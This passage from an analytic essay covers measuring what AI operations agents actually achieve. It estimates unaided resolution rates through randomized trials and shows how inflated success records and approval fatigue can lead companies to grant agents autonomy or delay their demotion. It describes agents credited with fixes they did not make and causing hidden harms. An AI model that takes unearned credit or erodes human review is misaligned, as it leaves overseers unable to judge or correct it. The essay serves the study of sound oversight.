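The other trial concerned delays in reading and writing data. From January 2020, doing nothing seemed slightly better than acting, though the difference could have been chance. In late March, acting became consistently better. Levy and colleagues don't know what had changed in the cloud. A company that relied on a p0 measured in February would have kept leaving these machines alone.

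Microsoft treats its interruption rates as confidential, so Levy and colleagues report only relative differences. These show roughly how machines left alone compared with the others, but not how many of those left alone turned out to be fine.

In a third trial, a gentler response to a certain storage error did better than a harsher one. Under the old policy, Microsoft stopped placing new virtual machines on the affected server and moved away those it could. After seven days, it forced off the rest and sent the server for diagnosis. The alternative was to return the server to normal service after the seven days. This prevented about 25% of the interruptions from this error during the trial, and about 50% once Microsoft adopted it everywhere. The old policy had evidently been disrupting customers on servers that could have stayed in service.

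Leaving machines alone also hurt customers. In April 2020, one machine in the do-nothing group of the read-and-write trial had 106 interruptions in a chain of failures. Such an outcome also distorts the comparison, because one machine can outweigh many ordinary ones.

### How many cases a trial needs

The cost of finding p0 depends mainly on how many cases have to go without the intervention. A common standard is to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the trial's *power*) while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. For two groups of equal size, the number needed is approximately

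cases per group = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p0(1 − p0)] / (p1 − p0)²

The 7.85 comes from the two standards just mentioned. If 80% of problems resolve with the agent and 70% would resolve without it, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 cases in each group. Because the formula squares the difference between these rates, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of cases.

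The groups can be unequal in size. An operator can withhold the agent from only one case in ten, which exposes fewer people to the risk but makes the comparison take longer. This table assumes that the agent succeeds 80% of the time. "Extra failures" are the withheld cases that failed but would have ended well with the agent, minus any that ended well but would have failed with it.

| Unaided success rate | Share withheld | Cases withheld | Total cases | Extra failures |
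|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Half | 80 | 160 | 16 |
| 60% | One in ten | 50 | 510 | 10 |
| 70% | Half | 290 | 580 | 29 |
| 70% | One in ten | 180 | 1,790 | 18 |
| 75% | Half | 1,090 | 2,180 | 55 |
| 75% | One in ten | 640 | 6,450 | 32 |

In the middle case, learning that the agent adds 10 points rather than 80 would leave about 18 to 29 problems unresolved at the time of the check. If an engineer then deals with them, the people affected lose, say, half an hour rather than going without help. A team that gets 20 alerts a day would need about a month for the trial with equal groups, or about three months if it withheld the agent from one case in ten. A support department with 50,000 conversations a month would have enough cases in about a day, although it would need to wait longer to see which customers came back.

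Sometimes a rough estimate of p0 will do. If p0 is around 70%, leaving 80 randomly chosen cases alone is enough to estimate it to within about 10 points either way. This would quickly show if an agent's impressive record consists mostly of problems that clear by themselves.

These numbers assume that the cases are independent. Thirty alerts from one faulty machine in a night provide much less evidence than 30 alerts from different machines, so the operator should assign the whole machine to one group, as Narya does.

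Copying runs can reduce the number of cases needed, because each task serves as its own comparison. To detect a 10-point gain, a trial would need about 75 pairs if the intervention never did harm, but about 230 if it rescued 20% of cases and harmed 10%. The fresh look in Xiao and colleagues' experiment changed so many results in both directions that confirming its 6.6-point gain would take about 460 tasks, more than four times as many as they had.

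### Deciding when to stop

The time a trial needs is hard to predict. Among Narya's trials that reached a clear answer, the shortest took 12 days, the longest 140, and the typical one about a month. Two others never produced a clear winner.

Narya ends a trial when the difference between the options becomes statistically significant. This limits use of the worse option, but it can mislead an operator who checks the results often. If two options are equally good, a single check at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a difference. With five checks spread evenly over the trial, the chance of at least one such error is about 14%, and with ten it is about 19%. An operator can avoid this increase by fixing the number of cases in advance or by requiring stronger evidence at each check. With five checks, a threshold of about 1.6% at each keeps the overall risk at 5%.

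Narya can also shift cases towards the better option as results come in. Levy and colleagues estimate that over two months, this would have caused 14.4% fewer interruptions than keeping fixed shares. But early bad luck can stop the better option from being tested further. In simulations of the disk-controller trial without safeguards, the method settled on one option 27% of the time, and in about a fifth of those cases it chose the worst one. Narya therefore waits for a minimum number of results before shifting, and in trials where conditions may change, it keeps sending 5% to 10% of machines to each option. Because it records the probability of every choice, analysts can later weight the results to allow for the changing shares.

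A trial should also have a limit on harm. For example, the operator can decide beforehand to end it if cases without the intervention produce more than ten serious complaints. The operator shouldn't wait for statistical significance to protect customers from obvious, serious harm.

### Ways of withholding help

A short random delay may be the easiest method to defend. When an alert fires, the system randomly chooses whether the agent may act immediately, after 5 minutes or after 15. Any problem that clears during the delay did so without the agent, which can then act on the rest. If problems have a half-life of 10 minutes, 29% will clear before the agent acts in the 5-minute group and 65% in the 15-minute group.

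This gives p0 for the first 15 minutes, but not for the rest of the day. The delay may also change how well the agent does. In one of Xiao and colleagues' comparisons, waiting one step before the fresh look increased its net gain from 7 to 11 of 93 tasks. For this reason, Duan and colleagues, who measured how often agents correct their own errors, call for experiments on the timing of help. The delay may even be worth keeping if it does no harm. If 65% of alerts clear within 15 minutes, the agent has about a third as many left to handle.

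Another option is to let the monitor detect problems without acting on them, as Meta did in its first comparison. People in that group still go without help, as in any other untreated group, but the operator knows which cases the monitor would have acted on and can compare only those. If advice raises the success rate of flagged sessions by 10 percentage points and the monitor flags 30% of sessions, the average over all sessions rises by only 3 points. A trial that uses all sessions must then compare about 11 times as many per group as a trial limited to flagged sessions.

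Companies that introduce an agent gradually can get an untreated group with little extra work. If only half of the teams can have the agent this month, the company can choose that half at random. This doesn't take help away from anyone who already had it. But teams differ, so ten teams with 100 alerts each usually provide less evidence than 1,000 alerts assigned separately. The teams without the agent will also keep fixing their own problems, so the trial compares the agent with people rather than with inaction.

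Operators can also randomise whole policies instead of single repairs, as Zhang and colleagues did with Deoxys, but they can estimate p0 this way only if one of the policies is to do nothing.

These trials should exclude cases that are too dangerous to leave alone, such as a suspected break-in, a program deleting customers' data, or a support conversation in which someone may be in danger. They should also exclude faults that never clear unaided, such as a wrong password. The operator can remove both kinds before assigning the remaining cases, and should report that the result doesn't apply to the excluded cases. To judge the agent on those, the operator can reproduce the fault in a test copy of the service or compare two reasonable repairs.

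Engineers also need permission to take over a withheld case that gets worse. Suppose that of 100 withheld alerts, 60 clear unaided, engineers take over 25, and 15 are still open when checked. Dropping the 25 from the analysis would put p0 at 60 out of 75, or 80%, which is probably too high because engineers took over the cases that were going badly. It is better to keep them in. p0 is then 60% if none of the 25 would have cleared unaided and 85% if all of them would have. An agent that succeeds on 90% of similar alerts therefore adds between 5 and 30 points, probably closer to 30.

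## How inflated records affect decisions to grant autonomy

A success record matters most when someone uses it to decide what an agent may do without asking. Microsoft's dashboard for Azure SRE Agent shows each response plan's success rate beside its autonomy level, so a manager who sees a high rate may well conclude that the approval step wastes engineers' time. If most of those incidents would have ended anyway, the manager is removing a check because of successes the agent didn't cause. The same could happen with a support agent whose record is mostly assumed resolutions, or with Meta's Wink, which looks far better judged by its 91% recovery rate than by the 4.2% drop in how often engineers stepped in.

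### A promotion rule for network repairs

Some engineers have turned this judgement into a formal rule. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), a paper from Microsoft's Azure Networking group, describes agents that repair routers, switches and other equipment in a large cloud. The agents have five levels of autonomy. At level 0, an agent suggests actions and a person carries them out. At level 1, it acts once a person approves. At level 2, it acts alone and a person reviews the work afterwards. At level 3, it handles approved categories of incident without human involvement. At level 4, it can also change its own procedures based on how past incidents turned out.

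An agent moves up a level after it has met a threshold on each of five measures for a minimum period. The paper doesn't give the thresholds. A high p0 affects all five:

| Measure | Effect of a high p0 |
|---|---|
| Success rate | Rises, because incidents that clear unaided count as successes |
| Average time to resolution | Falls, if the problems clear quickly |
| Share of actions that were unnecessary or incorrect | Should rise, if someone can recognise an unnecessary action |
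| How often the system undoes a repair | Falls, because the equipment is healthy when the system checks it |
| How often people overrule the agent | Probably falls, because people see few bad results |

Counting repairs that were later undone gives some protection against inflated records, because it exposes actions that made the equipment worse. The share of unnecessary actions should give the most protection, and Malik reports that agents acted when no action was needed in less than 5% of cases. But the paper doesn't explain how those cases were identified. A log will show if a router was already healthy when the agent acted, but if the router was faulty and would have recovered on its own four minutes later, the log will show the same fault, action and recovery as it would after a real repair.

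The 5% figure probably covers only the obvious cases. If it included both kinds of case, fewer than 5% of the incidents would have cleared unaided. That is possible for network equipment but surprisingly low, since 19.7% of the severe incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services recovered on their own.

Malik also reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of incidents with well-understood causes, in minutes instead of hours. A separate agent checks the equipment after each repair, watches for a relapse and undoes the repair if the check fails. This is much better than trusting a closed alert, but equipment that recovered by itself will pass the same check. The system also stores "causal links" between decisions and outcomes, but recording that a recovery followed an action doesn't establish that the action caused it. The paper reports no incidents in which nobody intervened.

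Crediting an agent with fixes it didn't make could do the most damage at level 4. An agent that refines its procedures based on outcomes will keep using a useless restart if the problem usually goes away afterward.

### Two types of incident

Suppose a company lets an agent act without approval on any type of incident where at least 90% of the agent's attempts end well. The company has records of 1,000 brief overloads (type A) and 1,000 stuck jobs (type B).

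| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Would clear unaided | 920 | 300 |
| Rescues | 10 | 550 |
| Harms | 20 | 0 |
| End well with the agent | 910 (91%) | 850 (85%) |
| Net gain | −10 | +550 |
| Decision under the 90% rule | Promote | Hold back |

The company promotes the agent for type A, where it does net damage, and holds it back for type B, where it helps. Changing the threshold doesn't fix this, because any threshold low enough to promote the agent for type B will also promote it for type A.

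More data doesn't help either, because it makes the manager more certain of the resolution rate with the agent (p1) but provides no information about the rate without it (p0). With 1,000 incidents, the 95% confidence interval for the 91% runs from about 89% to 93%, so a cautious manager might wait. With 10,000 incidents and the same rate, it runs from 90.4% to 91.6%, and the cautious manager promotes the agent too.

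The rule also penalises a sensible remedy, much as a monitor's record gets worse when it steps in only on persistent errors. Suppose the company makes the agent wait 15 minutes before acting, and all 920 self-clearing overloads end during the wait. If the agent still fixes 10 of the other 80, its effect changes from a net loss of 10 to a net gain of 10, but its success rate falls from 91% to 12.5%.

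### Hidden harms

In type A, 90 incidents end badly. The agent caused 20 of these failures, and the other 70 would have happened anyway, but they all look the same in the log. An engineer who skims the list will probably conclude that all 90 incidents were difficult.

The agent resolves 12.5% of the type A incidents that would otherwise fail (10 of 80) and causes about 2.2% of those that would otherwise clear to fail (20 of 920). By Vasudev and colleagues' formula for monitors, an agent with these rates helps only if more than about 15% of incidents would fail without it, but only 8% of type A incidents would.

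### Trust carried over to harder problems

An agent's record on problems that clear by themselves can also lead a company to trust it with problems that need a repair. If an agent handles 950 brief traffic spikes, 893 of which end well, and 50 faulty settings, 20 of which it repairs, its success rate across all 1,000 incidents is 91.3%. A company that applies the 90% rule to that rate would let the agent change settings without approval, although it fails to repair 60% of faulty settings.

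Malik's level 3 limits this risk by covering only approved categories of incident. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, also grants each level separately for each class of task. But the categories have to separate problems that resolve on their own from problems that don't. A category called "high memory use" could include both a nightly job that finishes at 4:00 and a program that keeps taking memory until it crashes.

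*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter rule: evidence can't justify a promotion if it is out of date or doesn't apply to the new permission. Successes on traffic spikes wouldn't count towards permission to change settings. Whoever applies the rule still has to know that the two problems differ.

### Demotions that come too late

Malik's system automatically demotes an agent for a category of incident if the agent's failure rate in that category passes a threshold within a set time. If failures rise across all categories, every agent can go back to only making suggestions. These safeguards are useful, but a high p0 makes them slow to respond.

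Suppose the company demotes the agent when more than 20% of incidents fail. If a faulty update stopped the agent from doing anything, its success rate on type B would drop from 85% to 30%, and the company would demote it quickly. On type A, the rate would rise from 91% to 92%. If the update instead made the agent destructive, so that it rescued nothing and spoiled some of the type A overloads that would have cleared on their own, it would have to spoil about 13% of them, or 120 per 1,000 incidents, before the failure rate reached 20%.

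*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that include AI agents, deliberately makes demotion easier than promotion. It recommends three to eight review cycles before a promotion, depending on the level. An agent loses its level at once after a critical error, or after its error rate exceeds the threshold for two cycles in a row, and any team member can trigger a demotion. This asymmetry is sensible, but it only speeds up the response to errors that people notice.

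*Soei* also demotes an agent that does worse when repeating earlier test runs, for example after a change of model. This could expose the faulty update much sooner, provided the tests include problems that don't resolve on their own.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) bases an agent's promotion on how often a person has to correct its work. The correction rate must be low and lower than it was three review periods earlier, and a person must authorise the promotion. At the lower levels, the reviewer sees each draft before it takes effect, so a later recovery can't influence the verdict. This is an advantage over counting resolved incidents. But Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate may only mean the reviewer has stopped checking carefully, and recommend testing reviewers periodically.

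### How people extend permissions

Most people who use agents have no formal rule for granting them more autonomy, so their habits matter too. When Anthropic studied users of its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026, the agent asked for approval before each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions.

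Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users, which suggests that many of them were still watching. Anthropic describes the shift as a steady accumulation of trust but also offers other explanations. Some users may just have been changing a default they disliked, and experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

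Much of this trust may be deserved. A new feature doesn't write itself, so p0 is close to zero for a lot of coding work. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. (Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.)

In surveys, people say that experience makes them more permissive. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners. Of those who answered, 57.0% said they were more likely to grant permission to a tool they trusted from experience or reputation, and 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably several times.

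In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work, from testing to security. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, and differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. One possible reason is that many agents apply a permission to a whole session or project, so trust could easily carry over from one kind of problem to another.

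Wu and colleagues also asked what would persuade developers to grant more autonomy. Of 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned reliability, 34% mentioned limits on what the agent can do, and 19% mentioned being able to undo or contain its mistakes. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited their agents' actions, so most would have trouble checking how an agent achieved its successes.

Some people set permissions task by task. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) found that students gave an agent wide freedom to plan and to retrieve files but wanted to confirm before it sent an email. They were sensibly responding to the stakes, but this doesn't show that they would notice which problems would resolve without the agent's help.

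### Why approvals are weak evidence

A record of few objections from people doesn't reliably show that an agent is safe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers and included one request with a clearly dangerous command in each session. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after seeing 50 or more requests.

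The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also arguing for an automated replacement for these approval requests. But Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or deadlines instead of growing trust. If a company gives an agent more autonomy because people rarely overrule it, the agent could qualify partly because it asks for approval so often that people stop reading the requests.

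### Whether a high p0 makes people more trusting

Experiments on medical judgements come closest to testing whether a high p0 misleads people. Shankar, Byrom and colleagues (2024), in *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect*, showed volunteers 40 fictitious patients, half of whom took a medicine that had no effect. Volunteers rated its effectiveness at 44 out of 100 on average when 80% of patients recovered with or without it, and at 19 when 20% did.

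The right answer was zero both times, and the volunteers had seen 20 untreated patients in each case. Showing a manager untreated cases may therefore not be enough. The record should also show the difference between the success rates for treated and untreated cases.

Doctors also credit treatments with recoveries that would have happened anyway. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had 118 physicians decide whether to give a useless treatment to 60 fictitious patients, 70% of whom recovered whether or not they were treated. An AI system had falsely labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the treatment and the other half as less sensitive. The physicians treated 78% of the first group and 37% of the second, and rated the treatment's effectiveness at 67.6 out of 100 for the first group and 47.2 for the second. Because they treated most of the "highly sensitive"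 patients, they saw few of them recover untreated. Similarly, when an agent acts on nearly every alert, its operator sees few problems resolve on their own.

These studies show that experienced Claude Code users auto-approve more often and that a high recovery rate makes a useless treatment look effective. It is a plausible inference that unearned successes lead companies to give agents more autonomy, but none of the studies of agents measured p0, and the medical experiments used invented diseases. Researchers could test the inference directly by showing managers the records of two agents with the same net gain but different p0, then asking how much autonomy each should have.

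### Limits on damage instead of success rates

Many engineers would reply that success rates shouldn't decide how much autonomy an agent gets. If an agent can affect only a few machines and the system can undo its actions, a mistake does little harm, and it may not matter much how many of the problems the agent was credited with fixing would have resolved anyway.

Malik's system works partly this way. Before a repair, it estimates which services and customers a failed action could affect, checks that other equipment could take over, and blocks the action if too much is at risk. It also saves the equipment's settings so it can restore them. Malik reports that no action had wider effects than predicted and that no unnecessary action affected customers. In a sample of nearly a million agent actions, Anthropic's study of autonomy found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, although Claude made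 these judgements without seeing the customers' whole systems.

The type A overloads show how much limits can achieve. Suppose each rescue saves customers 60 minutes of poor service and each harm causes 60 minutes of it. Then 10 rescues and 20 harms leave customers 600 minutes worse off. If automatic rollback cuts each harm to 5 minutes, they end up 500 minutes better off, although the agent is no better at repairs. The agent is worth running as long as the average harm causes less than 30 minutes of poor service. The net gain is −10 with or without rollback, so a manager who looked only at that figure would miss the difference.

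But the manager needs to know about the 20 harms to do this calculation, and the success rate doesn't show them. Rollback also works only if the system notices the damage and can reverse it. Restoring a router's settings doesn't bring back the calls that dropped in the meantime. Small harms also add up. An agent that handled 35,000 incidents like those in type A would cause 700 harms, each of which might be well within its limits.

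Limits are a good basis for letting an agent start work, because it has no record yet. But a company still needs a way to decide when to relax them. Malik's agents gain authority through "demonstrated reliability", which makes the decision depend on the success rate again. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* handles this better by treating a higher limit or a wider scope as a promotion that needs its own evidence. It recommends starting with small, closely monitored and, where possible, reversible actions.

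Low-risk, reversible actions can also make p0 harder to learn. *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment* found that people used a useless medicine less often when they knew it had side effects, and that this prevented them from overrating it. Similarly, operators have little reason to hold back a restart that seems harmless, so they rarely see what happens without it.

### A record that would support a decision

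To decide on autonomy, a manager needs p0, the rescues, the harms and the stakes for each type of problem. Suppose the company randomly withholds the agent from 100 further incidents of each type, and 92 of the overloads and 30 of the stuck jobs clear unaided. A useful record might look like this, with invented stakes:

| | Type A: brief overloads | Type B: stuck jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Ended well with the agent | 910 of 1,000 | 850 of 1,000 |
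| Ended well unaided | 92 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Net gain per 1,000 (95% interval) | −10 (−70 to +50) | +550 (+460 to +640) |
| Possible rescues per 1,000 | 0 to 80 | 550 to 700 |
| Possible harms per 1,000 | 10 to 90 | 0 to 150 |
| Usual cost of a harm | An hour of slow pages | A late report |
| Worst likely harm | The overload spreads to other services | A job runs twice and charges customers twice |
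| Reasonable decision | Wait 15 minutes, then act with approval | Act without approval, except on jobs that handle payments |

The ranges for rescues and harms come from Ciocănea-Teodorescu and colleagues' limits and treat the two success rates as exact. Engineers can narrow these ranges by examining the failures. If errors rose sharply right after the agent's restart in 20 of the 90 failed overloads, the agent probably caused about 20 harms. Since the net gain is about −10, it would then have made about 10 rescues.

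A hundred incidents with the agent withheld are plenty for type B, but too few to tell whether the agent slightly helps or slightly harms in type A. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference there would need about 12,200 incidents in each group. The manager can decide without that trial. If 92 of 100 overloads clear unaided, the true share is probably between 85% and 96%, so even a perfect agent could make a difference in only 4 to 15 of every hundred, which is a weak reason to let it act immediately and without approval.

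The agent's record will also go out of date. At Microsoft, for example, it took only a few months for acting on slow disks to become better than doing nothing. The company deploying the agent could therefore keep withholding it from a random 2% of low-stakes incidents after promoting it, and demote it if its success rate no longer clearly exceeds the rate in that group. For stuck jobs, this would leave about 11 more in every 1,000 unresolved until an engineer dealt with them.
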